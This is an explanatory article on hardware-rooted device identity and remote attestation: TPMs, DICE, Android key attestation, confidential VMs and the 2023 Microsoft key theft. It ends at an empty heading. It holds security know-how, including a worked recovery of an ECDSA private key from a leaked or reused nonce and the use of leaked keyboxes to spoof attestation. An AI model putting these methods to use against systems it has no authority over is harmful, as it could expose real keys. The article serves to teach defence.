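# Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for AI Systems: Secure Enclaves, Hardware Security Modules and Remote Attestation

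## Why keep a key in hardware, and in what kind of hardware?

Hardware-rooted device identity recognises a particular computer, phone or server by a cryptographic key that its secure hardware holds and does not release. A message signed with that key gives a remote service evidence that the device took part. A related technique, remote attestation, lets a machine send signed evidence about its hardware and the software it started with. Both techniques are older than today's AI systems, and ordinary laptops and phones already contain the parts they need. AI companies now use them to decide who may access restricted models, to protect model weights and customer data on servers, and to identify AI agents, which are programs that act online on someone's behalf.

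### Secrets that work for whoever copies them

Most online access depends on secrets, such as passwords, that work as well for a thief as for their owner. After a user signs in, the website usually gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request so that the user does not have to type the password again. Programs get an access token, a string of characters that serves the same purpose. The internet standard for the most common kind, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), calls it a bearer token, meaning that anyone who holds it can use it without proving possession of a cryptographic key. The standard requires encryption in transit, and issuers can give tokens a short life (the standard's example lasts an hour), but a copy works exactly as the original does until it expires.

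In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) describe malware families such as LummaC2 that read cookies from a browser's files and memory and send them to an attacker's server. Criminals then bundle and sell the access. The three Google engineers say no software-only defence reliably prevents this on any operating system, because malware with this level of access can read whatever the browser can read. In their solution, Chrome creates a key in the computer's secure hardware, and the website issues new, short-lived cookies only to a browser that can prove it can use that key. In May, Google announced in *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) that Workspace customers using Chrome on Windows would have this protection by default.

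### The Microsoft key theft of 2023

Copying does far more damage when the copied secret is the key that signs tokens. A large provider signs its tokens with a private key so that its services can recognise them, and anyone who obtains that key can forge tokens for any user. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which several investigators tie to the Chinese state, used such a key to forge tokens for Microsoft's email service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the group entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador in Beijing. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

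Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped replacing them entirely in 2021 after the process caused a large outage, and it had no alert for the age of its active keys. A consumer key still should not have given access to government mail. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains the second mistake that allowed this. From 2018, the company published its consumer and enterprise keys at the same address. When the mail system switched to that address in 2022, its developers assumed that a shared library checked which kind of key had signed a token, but the library checked only that the signature was mathematically valid.

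The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the forgeries, through an alert it had written itself using a log available only with a premium licence. How the group got the key is still unexplained. Microsoft first said that the most probable source was a "crash dump", a snapshot of a failed program's memory, which had carried the key out of the protected network in 2021. In March 2024 it corrected this, saying it had never found a crash dump containing the key. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including one involving a quantum computer, and the Cyber Safety Review Board closed its review with none of them proved. A copyable key is dangerous partly because copying leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing, and an owner who doesn't know how the key was copied can't tell whether the weakness has been fixed.

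### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A private key avoids the bearer token's weakness only if its owner can prove possession without revealing the key. Digital signatures make this possible. The definitions here follow the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* from NIST, the US standards institute.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same output, so the hash can stand in for the whole message. A key pair consists of a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The owner runs the message's hash and the private key through a signing algorithm to get a signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message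 since.

A device can use its key to sign in through challenge and response. The server sends a new random number, the device signs it, and the server checks the signature. Because the number is different each time, an attacker cannot reuse a recorded signature. The server stores only the public key, so someone who steals its database still cannot sign for the device.

A public key is only a number and doesn't identify its owner. As NIST remarks, anyone who has a consistent key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certification authority, that a given public key belongs to a given owner. The authority's own key may need a certificate from a higher authority, and so on up, forming a certificate chain. Software uses the public key in each certificate to verify the signature on the one below, until it reaches a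 root key that it already trusts without a signature from a higher authority. For device keys, the root usually belongs to the company that made the chip.

### One leaked number gives away the key

Security keys and phone enclaves commonly sign with the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which has a weakness that matters for hardware and can be shown with a little arithmetic.

Everyone who uses the algorithm shares a curve, a starting point G on it, and a number n, the smallest number of copies of G that add up to zero. The private key d is a secret whole number smaller than n. The public key is the point Q = d·G, the sum of d copies of G. Computing Q from d is quick, but no published method can recover d from Q in practical time on today's computers at the key sizes in use.

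To sign, the device hashes the message to a number z and picks a fresh secret number k, the nonce. It computes the point k·G and takes that point's first coordinate, reduced modulo n, as r. Then it computes

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n

and the signature is the pair (r, s). Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k, again modulo n.

An onlooker knows r, s and z. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, k and d, and the key is safe as long as both stay unknown. If k gets out, the equation rearranges to

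d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod n

and the private key follows from a single signature.

On the toy curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, the point G = (5, 1) has order n = 19. The private key d = 7 gives the public key Q = 7·G = (0, 6). The message hashes to z = 5, and the device picks k = 3. The point 3·G is (10, 6), so r = 10. The inverse of 3 modulo 19 is 13, because 3 × 13 = 39 = 2 × 19 + 1. So s is 13 × (5 + 10 × 7) = 975 modulo 19, which is 6, and the device publishes the signature (r, s) = (10, 6).

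Now suppose an attacker learns that k was 3. Then s·k − z = 6 × 3 − 5 = 13. The inverse of 10 modulo 19 is 2, since 10 × 2 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying 13 by 2 gives 26, which leaves 7, the private key. The steps are the same for the 256-bit numbers of a real device, and a computer does them immediately.

The attacker does not need to see k if the device uses it twice. Suppose the same device signs a second message, with z = 8, and k is again 3. It publishes (10, 7). The repeated 10 shows that k was reused. Subtracting one signing equation from the other gives k = (5 − 8) / (6 − 7) = 3, and the attacker can then compute d as before.

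Leaking part of a nonce can also expose the private key. Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020) showed that if 80 of a nonce's 256 bits are the same in every signature, five signatures reveal the key, even to an attacker who doesn't know those bits. Four fixed bits are enough if the attacker collects more signatures. Standard ECDSA therefore needs good random numbers, which Pornin notes are hard to produce on small devices such as smartcards. He wrote the specification for a version that needs none and computes the nonce k from the private key and the message instead. NIST warns that implementers must guard this version against side-channel attacks, which measure a device's timing, power use or emissions as it works, and fault attacks, which deliberately disturb the calculation. *ECDSA Cracking Methods* (Buchanan, Gilchrist and Finlow-Bates, 2025) shows how a fault attack can compute the private key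 d from one correct signature and one with a corrupted r, both on the same message and with the same k.

A chip that never exports the private key d can still leak it through the signing nonce k, so the hardware has to protect every calculation that uses the key as well as the stored key itself.

### Five places to keep a key

Designers have built several kinds of hardware to protect keys from different types of attackers. The table lists the aims of each kind. Researchers have broken examples of every kind, using methods that range from exploiting software bugs to probing circuit boards.

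| Hardware | What it holds | Who can ask it to sign | What its designers mainly meant it to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component in a PC or server | Keys for that machine, and a record of what it loaded at start-up | Software on the machine; some keys also need a PIN or a matching start-up record | Malware that tries to copy keys; a thief who moves the disk to another computer |
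| Phone secure enclave, a separate secure processor beside the main one | Keys for apps and sign-in; the data behind passcode, fingerprint and face checks | Apps, each with its own keys, often after the owner passes a check | A compromised operating system that tries to read keys; a thief who guesses passcodes |
| Security key, a small portable device | Sign-in keys for the owner's website accounts | A website, through the browser, after a touch and sometimes a PIN | Fake websites; malware that tries to copy keys or to sign without a touch |
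| Hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device in a data centre | An organisation's keys, such as those that sign certificates or tokens | Servers and administrators with the right credentials | Intruders on the organisation's servers; insiders; someone who opens the case |
| Server trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor | A running program, its data and any keys it uses | Whatever callers the program inside accepts | The machine's own operating system, other customers' software and the cloud provider's administrators |

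Server TEEs are also called "enclaves", but Apple's Secure Enclave is a dedicated processor that runs Apple's code, while a server TEE runs whatever code the customer puts in it. A server TEE is therefore only as safe as the program inside it, and outsiders need remote attestation to find out which program that is. An HSM or a security key, by contrast, offers a small, fixed set of operations.

The third column matters as much as the fourth. All five devices are designed to stop an attacker from extracting the key, but a device that signs for an authorised program will also sign for malware that has taken over that program. Cryptographers call a device in this position a signing oracle, meaning that the attacker can get signatures from it without learning the key. A TPM is exposed to this because the software that sends it signing requests runs on the same machine as the malware. It still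 helps the defender, because the thief can no longer copy a secret once and sell it, and must keep a foothold on the victim's computer for as long as the access is to last. A security key limits the damage further by requiring a touch for each signature, although most have no screen to show the owner what they are about to sign.

Microsoft's repairs after 2023 address the same concern at the scale of a cloud provider. The Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended isolated storage for signing keys, in dedicated HSMs where feasible, while granting that traditional HSMs may not cope with some workloads. By September 2024 Microsoft had moved the signing keys for consumer accounts and for Entra ID, its enterprise identity service, into HSMs and an isolated area of Windows, and had automated their replacement. This protects the keys from copying, but an HSM signs what the signing service sends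 it, and that service is ordinary software. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the consumer signing service now runs in confidential virtual machines, which are whole virtual machines inside a TEE. By Microsoft's November 2025 count, summarised on its documentation site, about 95% of the machines that sign for Entra ID had also moved to confidential virtual machines. Microsoft has also begun building its own HSM chips into Azure, which cuts the delay of calling a separate device and partly addresses the Board's doubt about scale. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) presents the chips as protection for cloud and AI workloads.

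This hardware affects who can produce a signed token, but none of it would have fixed the mail system's failure to check which kind of key had signed one. A token signed with the consumer key would still have opened enterprise mailboxes even if the key had always been kept in an HSM.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A signature from a hardware key can be evidence that this key signed this message, that this machine runs this software, or that this person is acting.

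The mathematics of a signature shows only that a particular key signed. To conclude that a particular device signed, we also need to know that the key stayed inside the hardware and that somebody correctly recorded which device holds it. A claim about the device's software needs further evidence, which remote attestation tries to supply. The signature is weakest as evidence about a person. A touch shows that someone was there, and a PIN or fingerprint check narrows down who it was, but neither shows that this person understood or wanted the request that the device signed. NIST defines the "entity" behind a signature as an individual, an organisation, a device or a process, and the signature values r and s don't show which of these signed.

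The tokens forged in 2023 show that a genuine signature does not prove that a legitimate machine issued a token or that the user signed in. The tokens were signed with Microsoft's own 2016 key, but the machine that issued them was not part of Microsoft's identity system, and Gina Raimondo had not signed in. The mail system verified the signature and assumed the other two claims were true.

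## How does a device get its identity, and who vouches for it?

A device gets its identity in the factory. The chip receives or generates a random secret and derives a key pair from it, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public key. Later certificates chain back to this one, so a server that accepts the device's signature relies on the manufacturer to keep accurate records and protect secrets.

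### From the factory to the first certificate

Pigweed's *Open Profile for DICE*, a specification that fills in details of a wider industry standard, describes three ways to give a device a certified identity. First, the manufacturer can generate a secret outside the chip, prepare a matching certificate, write both into the device and destroy its copy of the secret. Second, the chip can create the secret by combining its own randomness with randomness from outside, at least 256 bits of each, and output only the public key, which a certification authority in the factory then signs. Third, the manufacturer can keep a database of hashed public keys, and an online authority issues a certificate on request for any key whose hash is in the database.

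A factory that generates device secrets outside the chip could keep copies and impersonate its customers' devices. Generating them on the chip removes that risk, but a thief who steals the factory authority's signing key can certify fake devices. If a chip's secret is never set, it is all zeros and anyone could compute the chip's keys, so the profile requires the factory to test that a zero secret does not reproduce the chip's results.

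The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, says in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) that data centres care about these certificates because they make it harder to slip counterfeit parts into the supply chain and let customers check who made the machines that run their work. This assurance is strongest when the chipmaker and the cloud operator are different companies, because both would have to take part in a deception. Cloud providers increasingly make their own chips, which removes that separation.

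### DICE: a new secret for each layer of code

A fixed secret identifies a chip but not the code on it. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) ties the chip's identity to its code. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines DICE for designers working without a TPM, and Android has adopted DICE.

When the chip starts, the first code to run is normally built into the hardware. Only this code can read the unique device secret, U. It hashes the next program, C₁, and computes

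S₁ = HMAC(U, H(C₁))

where H is a hash function and HMAC is a standard way to mix a secret with other data so that nobody can work back to the secret. The start-up code then locks U until the next reset, erases any traces of it from memory, and hands S₁ to C₁. That program repeats the step for the next one, C₂:

S₂ = HMAC(S₁, H(C₂))

and the chain continues up through the device's software.

A small example shows the effect, using (secret + hash)² modulo 97 in place of HMAC, though this is far too weak for real use. If U is 20 and the two hashes are 11 and 5, then S₁ is 88, the remainder of (20 + 11)² = 961, and S₂ is 16, the remainder of (88 + 5)² = 8649. If someone alters C₁ so that its hash becomes 12, S₁ becomes 54 and S₂ becomes 86, so C₂ gets a different secret even though its code hasn't changed.

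Each layer also computes a key pair from its secret and signs a certificate containing the next layer's public key and code hash. Malware therefore can't avoid measurement by writing its own certificate, as the Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* points out, because the previous layer has measured and certified it before it runs. This works only if each layer destroys or locks its own secret before handing over control. If malware replaced C₂ and obtained S₁, it could compute the honest C₂'s secret and impersonate it.

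DICE also lets a device recover after an attack. An attacker who steals S₁ through a bug in C₁ can impersonate the device running that version. When the manufacturer fixes the bug, the hash of C₁ changes, which gives the device a new S₁ that the attacker cannot compute without U. Verifiers can then refuse the old version. The start-up code itself cannot be recovered this way. The Trusted Computing Group lets manufacturers update it, but DICE does not measure those updates, so outsiders have to trust them. The standard also allows a manufacturer to know U, and anyone who has U and the code can compute every later secret.

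### How a TPM links a new key to its factory key

A TPM starts from a large random seed that nobody can read out. It derives an endorsement key from the seed, and the maker of the TPM or of the computer certifies the public half. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024), a draft for public review, advises against signing with this key on personal devices, because the key is unique and long-lived and could identify the user. Servers and routers may sign with it, since their owners want to identify them. On a typical PC, the endorsement key only decrypts, and the TPM needs a separate attestation key to sign.

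A server then has to find out whether the attestation key really is in the same TPM as the endorsement key. Google's *Credential Activation* explains the exchange that settles this:

1. The computer sends the server both public keys and the attestation key's properties, such as a rule that it can never leave the TPM. The server checks the endorsement key's certificate.
2. The server picks a secret and encrypts it so that only a TPM holding both keys can recover it.
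3. The computer passes this challenge to its TPM and indicates which two keys to use. If both match, the TPM decrypts the secret.
4. The computer returns the secret, and the server can now trust the attestation key.

To bind the secret to the attestation key in the second step, the server chooses a random number r and encrypts it to the endorsement key. It then encrypts the secret under a key K = KDF(r, N), where KDF is a key derivation function and N is a hash of the attestation key's public half and properties. The TPM recovers r but computes N from the attestation key it holds, so a different key gives a different N and the wrong K. A fraudster could submit an attestation key made in software alongside a genuine endorsement certificate, but the TPM would not release the secret.

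The attestation key can also certify other keys in the TPM. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* describes how the attestation key signs another key's properties, so that a certification authority can confirm that this key cannot leave the TPM either. The key in daily use is then three steps removed from the manufacturer.

If a TPM's firmware has a serious flaw, the platform's owner may be able to replace the seed, but this destroys the old endorsement keys and makes their certificates useless. The 2024 draft adds a less drastic option, an endorsement key that depends on the firmware's hash, which is an idea borrowed from DICE. Updating the firmware then gives the TPM a new endorsement key that the flawed version cannot access.

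### One certificate for 100,000 devices

A security key can prove its model to a website without revealing which individual device it is. When the owner registers it, the device creates a new key pair for that site and can sign the new public key with an attestation key installed at the factory. According to Yubico's *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata*, all YubiKey 5 devices from one production batch share the same attestation certificate, and industry guidance is that each certificate should cover at least 100,000 devices.

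Larger batches give device owners more privacy but increase the damage from an extracted key. In a discussion of the WebAuthn standard, Ackermann imagined a manufacturer with ten million devices and one attestation key. If an attacker extracted the key from a single device, the manufacturer would have to revoke all ten million. Splitting them into batches of 100,000, each with its own key, would limit the revocation to one per cent of the devices, and a website could learn from the certificate only which of the hundred batches a device came from. Up to 99,999 other owners would still lose their attestation if one device were compromised. In *To attest or not to attest, this is the question*, Bindel, Gama and colleagues say that recalling a batch is arguably impractical for consumers.

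Android phones originally used batch keys too, with the same minimum of 100,000 devices per key. An app asks the phone to create a key, and the secure hardware returns a certificate describing the key and how the phone started up. A server checks that the certificate chain ends at Google's root. Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* also requires the server to check each certificate against Google's revocation list and to trust only the description nearest the root. Without the last rule, someone with an attested key could fool the server by using it to sign one more certificate that falsely describes a key held in ordinary software.

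### Leaked keyboxes

A keybox is the file that carries a factory attestation key and its certificates into an Android phone. Manufacturers normally encrypt it so that only the intended phone can open it. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that development tools often accept unencrypted keyboxes for testing, and that keyboxes start to leak when a manufacturer or supplier uses these unencrypted files in real products. Google forbids this but has no practical way to test every phone automatically, and relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and audits.

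Anyone who copies an unencrypted keybox can sign false descriptions with it. A phone with a replaced or altered operating system can then pass as an untouched one, and a key stored in ordinary software can pass as one stored in hardware. The signatures are valid, as they were with Microsoft's stolen key in 2023, so a service can detect the fraud only if it knows that the key has leaked.

Much of the demand for leaked keys comes from people who modify their own phones and want apps to keep working. A-SIT Plus considers leaked keys a poor tool for mass fraud, because criminals would need a steady supply of unrevoked keys and phishing is cheaper. Sellers offer "working keyboxes", but community reports suggest that Google often revokes them within days or a couple of weeks, and that many buyers get a key that is already useless. This evidence is anecdotal, and a key that is rarely used would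 be harder to notice.

Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations, monitoring social media and taking reports from researchers. It usually revokes a key within several days. It also considers how many phones a revocation would affect, and usually waits if those phones can securely get new keys, so a leaked key from a popular model may stay valid longer. Revocation only works at services that check the list, and there it affects every honest owner in the batch. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* notes that, with factory keys, those owners needed a repair by the manufacturer to fix the problem.

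*Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes how Google replaced attestation keys installed at the factory with a system called Remote Key Provisioning. Each phone generates its own permanent key pair, and the manufacturer uploads only the public key to Google. When the phone first goes online, it creates a supply of attestation keys and signs a request for certificates with its permanent private key. Google's server checks the request and returns certificates that generally last up to two months. Google can refuse new certificates to phones running software it knows is compromised, then resume issuing them after an update. It can also revoke one phone's key without affecting other phones.

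How well this resists attack depends on where the permanent key is kept. The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* describes a gradual move from the simplest version, in which the key belongs to the phone's trusted execution environment, to later versions that use DICE and let only the chip's start-up code reach the key. An attacker who breaks either kind gets the identity of one phone rather than a whole batch.

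The move from factory keys to remote provisioning has taken years. Bires expected Android 13 to make remote provisioning compulsory. A-SIT Plus says it became compulsory with Android 15, but Android Developers describe it as optional in that version. Phones that launch with Android 16 use only remote provisioning. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* records that phones with remote provisioning moved fully to a new Google root certificate on 10 April 2026. Older phones with factory keys still depend on the old root, so any service that accepts them has to keep checking for leaked keyboxes.

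### Privacy against revocation

Batches exist because a unique device certificate would make a device's owner easy to track. If a laptop showed the same certificate to a bank, a clinic and a political forum, the three could match their records. The owner could not delete the certificate as easily as a cookie, and a PC's endorsement certificate is typically valid for five to ten years. An unchanging internet address can also link visits (tpm2-software, 2020).

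One alternative to batches is a privacy authority. The computer shows its endorsement certificate only to this authority, which runs credential activation and certifies a fresh attestation key for each website. A bank can then recognise a returning device without sharing an identifier with the clinic. If someone compromises a device, the authority can refuse it new certificates without affecting other devices. But to revoke certificates it has already issued, the authority needs a record of which device got which, which would also let it follow a user from site to site. Bindel and colleagues add that the authority must stay online and must not certify rogue devices.

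Some manufacturers run such an authority themselves and promise to keep no records. Janssen Project's *Platform Authenticator Support* describes a scheme in which the authority certifies each new sign-in key separately and stores neither the key nor its accompanying hash. Certifying keys separately avoids revoking a whole batch, but an authority without records can't later identify the certificates it gave to one bad device. For Android, Google splits the work so that the server that verifies a phone's permanent key does not see its attestation keys. Bires says this makes it impossible for Google to link the permanent key to the attestation keys. That holds only while Google keeps the servers separate, which a phone's owner can't check.

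Direct anonymous attestation replaces this promise with mathematics. The TPM creates a secret number x, and an issuer, after checking the endorsement key, signs x without seeing it. When the TPM later signs for a website, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the site that the issuer certified the TPM's secret but reveals neither the secret nor the issuer's signature. It can also supply a pseudonym for that site,

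J = H(site)ˣ mod p

where H turns the site's name into a suitable number and p is a large prime. With a toy p of 23 and x = 3, a site whose name hashes to 4 sees 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. A site whose name hashes to 9 sees 9³ = 729, which leaves 16. Each site recognises the device when it returns, but with numbers of realistic size the two sites cannot tell that 18 and 16 came from the same TPM, even if the issuer helps them.

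The weakness appears when someone extracts x. If x becomes public, every site can compute the pseudonym it would produce and block it. If the thief keeps x private, sites don't know which number to block. The first site can ban pseudonym 18 for bad behaviour, but the second can't recognise the same device as 16. The first version of WebAuthn allowed direct anonymous attestation, and the second dropped it. Bindel and colleagues propose another mode for WebAuthn, in which a batch of devices could regain its security after an attacker has broken one of them, without giving up its members' privacy.

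### Who decides which devices count?

All these schemes need someone to decide which hardware and software is genuine, and that party can shut out competitors as well as attackers. In 2023 Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let a website request a signed statement about a visitor's browser and device from a third party, such as the maker of the operating system. They wanted to help sites detect bots, advertising fraud and compromised devices without tracking people. Critics, including Mozilla, feared that sites would turn away any browser or operating system that the large vendors had not approved. The engineers had considered withholding the statement on a small share of visits so that sites could not insist on it, but sites would then have to admit some bots too. Google withdrew the plan in November 2023 and turned to a narrower version for web content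 inside Android apps.

Android apps already have something similar in Google's Play Integrity service, which tells an app whether it is running on a phone with certified Android. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) examined 6,281 apps that call the service and found that most of the calls came from third-party packages, not the developers' own code. Some developers may therefore be excluding phones without deliberately choosing to.

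GrapheneOS, a security-focused operating system for Google's Pixel phones, can pass Play Integrity's basic check but fails the higher ones. Its users complain that a phone running official software with known, unpatched holes can pass checks that their fully updated phone fails. GrapheneOS's *Attestation compatibility guide* asks developers to use Android's hardware attestation directly. Play Integrity's strongest level already relies on this attestation, and an app that reads it directly can accept other operating systems and check how recent the security patches are.

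Google argues that apps need protection from abuse, and that certified phones have passed its tests. It also argues, in *High assurance digital credentials on Android*, that open interfaces give every wallet app the same hardware-backed evidence, so users are not tied to one brand or app. That is a fair description of the hardware interface, but an app that requires a high Play Integrity verdict still lets Google decide which operating systems are acceptable. Under GrapheneOS's alternative, the app's developer decides and has to keep a list of trusted systems up to date, which a small company may not want to do. Even Yubico, which benefits when sites insist on approved hardware, warns that requiring attestation is an invasive policy.

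GrapheneOS also recommends pinning, in which an app stores a phone's key at first contact and requires the same key afterwards. An attacker then can't use a leaked keybox to impersonate that phone. The app still needs someone to vouch for the phone at first contact.

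## What does remote attestation prove about a machine?

In remote attestation, a machine hashes each piece of code it loads, and its secure hardware signs the hashes with an attestation key. A remote party then compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. The factory certificates behind the attestation key show only that the signature came from genuine hardware, so everything the remote party learns about the software comes from the hashes.

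### Who checks the evidence

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for these exchanges called RATS, short for Remote ATtestation procedureS. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines its roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier judges the evidence against a policy and issues a verdict, which the relying party uses to make a decision. In one example, a manufacturer wants to keep customers from copying a machine learning model on its devices, so its server sends a device the model's decryption key only after the device has passed attestation.

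The verifier relies on two other parties. An endorser, usually the hardware's manufacturer, vouches that the device measures and signs correctly. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that a healthy machine should report. One organisation can hold several of these roles. If a cloud provider supplies the reference values and runs the verifier for its own servers, the customer still has to trust the provider.

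A verdict can reach the relying party by two routes. In the passport model, the machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed verdict and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work because many relying parties can accept the same verdict, but the machine may have changed since the verifier issued it. The background-check model produces a new verdict for each request, but it may reveal details of the machine's software to every relying party the machine contacts.

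With either route, an attacker could record good evidence, compromise the machine and then replay the recording. RFC 9334 describes three defences:

- The machine can add a signed timestamp. This requires a trustworthy clock, and many TEEs have no clock of their own.
- The verifier can send an unpredictable number for the machine to sign along with the evidence, as in the challenge and response used to sign in. This number is also called a nonce but, unlike the nonce in an ECDSA signature, it is not secret.
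- A central service can regularly send everyone a new epoch identifier, which machines include in their evidence. The verifier then doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for each machine, but it will accept any evidence from the current epoch, including a replay.

None of these removes the delay between signing and use. A machine can change immediately after it signs, so the relying party has to set a maximum age for the evidence it accepts.

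### Replaying a start-up log

A TPM has registers that hold hashes, called platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a chosen value into one of the registers that record start-up. It can only extend the register:

new = H(old ‖ measurement)

where ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The Linux distribution Debian includes a short check of this rule, Debian's *TEST-70-TPM2.pcrextend.sh*, which extends a register with the word "foobar". It then confirms that the new value is the SHA-256 hash of the old value joined to the SHA-256 hash of "foobar". Because the hash works in only one direction, nobody can remove a measurement afterwards, as Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, explain.

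A toy version shows what happens when one component changes. Each measurement is a single digit. The machine extends the register by appending the digit to the old value, squaring the result and taking the remainder after dividing by 97. The register starts at 0, and the machine loads its firmware, then a bootloader, then the kernel, which is the core of its operating system.

| Component | Normal measurement | Register after a normal start | Register if the bootloader's measurement is 6 |
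|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 3 | 3² = 9, leaving 9 | 3² = 9, leaving 9 |
| Bootloader | 5 | 95² = 9025, leaving 4 | 96² = 9216, leaving 1 |
| Kernel | 8 | 48² = 2304, leaving 73 | 18² = 324, leaving 33 |

As in DICE, each component measures the next before starting it, so the register already includes the altered bootloader's measurement when the bootloader begins to run. The bootloader can then report a false measurement of the kernel, but none of the ten possible digits would change the register from 1 to 73. With a real hash, nobody can feasibly find a series of measurements that would produce the expected value.

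The verifier then checks the machine as follows:

1. It sends a random nonce, say 41.
2. The TPM signs the register's value together with 41. This signed statement is a quote.
3. The machine returns the quote and a log that lists each component and its measurement.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then repeats the calculation using the log.

After a normal start, the log contains 3, 5 and 8, and the calculation gives 73, which matches the quote. If the altered bootloader doesn't change the log, the calculation gives 33, which also matches the quote, but the verifier doesn't find 6 among its reference values. If the bootloader changes the 6 in the log to 5, the calculation gives 73, which doesn't match the 33 that the TPM signed. The log therefore needs no protection of its own. The IETF's *Network Device RIV* (2020), a draft on checking routers and similar equipment, treats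 the log as the evidence and the registers as a way to certify it.

Malware could try to invent a register value and ask the TPM to sign it. The attestation key prevents this because it signs only quotes (Wisehart, 2026, *Remote Attestation*). But the TPM relies on other code to take the measurements and supply the hashes. If the very first code to run on the machine supplies a false hash, the TPM will sign it, so that code is part of the root of trust.

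Intel's verifier replays the log and then applies its policy to individual entries, for example to require that Secure Boot is on. If a verifier skipped the log and compared the register with one expected value, any routine firmware update would make a healthy machine fail. Secure Boot, a separate feature, blocks code that lacks an approved signature. Measurement doesn't block code, but it can expose a malicious driver that has a valid signature, and an organisation can then refuse to give that machine the certificates it needs to join the network. Wisehart calls doing this for a whole organisation "a tremendous undertaking", because the organisation has to control how it builds and distributes firmware and kernels.

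### Reports from confidential virtual machines

A TPM quote covers the whole computer, including host software that a cloud customer neither chose nor controls. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP produce a narrower report about one confidential virtual machine and the processor firmware that protects it. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) assumes that the cloud provider may run a malicious hypervisor, the program that starts and manages virtual machines, and that the customer trusts the provider only to keep its virtual machine running.

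The main fields below come from Intel's description of its quote and AMD's specification of its attestation report.

| What the verifier wants to know | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| What was in the virtual machine at launch? | MRTD, a 48-byte hash | MEASUREMENT, a 48-byte hash |
| What did it load afterwards? | RTMR0 to RTMR3, four registers that software can extend | No matching field |
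| Which firmware protects it? | TEE_TCB_SVN, a set of version numbers, and MRSEAM, a hash of Intel's TDX module | Version numbers for the current, committed, reported and launch firmware |
| Can the host inspect it for debugging? | The DEBUG bit in TDATTRIBUTES | The DEBUG bit in POLICY |
| What data did the virtual machine add? | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes |
| Which processor signed? | A platform identifier in the header | CHIP_ID, unless the platform hides it |

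AMD's firmware builds the launch measurement one page of memory at a time, hashing the previous result together with the new page and a description of it, so a hypervisor that changes a page or its declared type changes the final hash. On Intel's processors, the four extendable registers cover later stages, such as the kernel and its start-up options, as Linux kernel developers explain. Powell suggests that AMD customers run a virtual TPM inside the virtual machine to extend the chain of measurements in a similar way.

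Even the launch measurement has gaps. For example, according to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, it does not cover the contents of the page that tells an AMD virtual machine which processor features it has. AMD's security processor checks those contents against a policy, but this protects the virtual machine only if its kernel uses the checked values throughout start-up.

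Remote attestation shows which firmware version a machine is running, which the verifier needs to know because old firmware may have known vulnerabilities. Even when a quote's signature is valid, Intel's verification software can return a result such as "out of date" or "configuration needed", and the relying party has to decide whether to accept the quote. The verifier's own data also goes out of date, so Intel requires verifiers to refresh it at least every 30 days.

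AMD reports several firmware versions because a provider can update firmware while virtual machines are running. The current version may be a trial that the provider can still undo, so Powell recommends checking the committed version, which is the oldest the provider can return to. The launch version also matters because someone may have attacked a virtual machine through a flaw in the old firmware before the update fixed it.

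In Intel's debug mode, the host can read the virtual machine's processor state and private memory. The hardware still signs a valid quote, so a verifier that checked only the signature and the launch measurement could send secrets to an unprotected machine. Intel says to treat any virtual machine with the debug bit set as untrusted. AMD's policy field has a similar bit, which is 0 when debugging is forbidden and 1 when it is allowed, according to Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation*.

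The processor signs the report's **free data** field without interpreting it. A virtual machine can create a key pair and fill the field's 64 bytes with the verifier's 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash of the public key. A customer who encrypts data to that public key then knows that the reported virtual machine holds the private key, provided its code doesn't give the key away. Without this link, an attacker could pass the report off as evidence about another machine. AMD also lets the host request a report about a virtual machine, but the firmware then fills the field with zeros, so the host cannot insert its own key.

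### Adding a GPU

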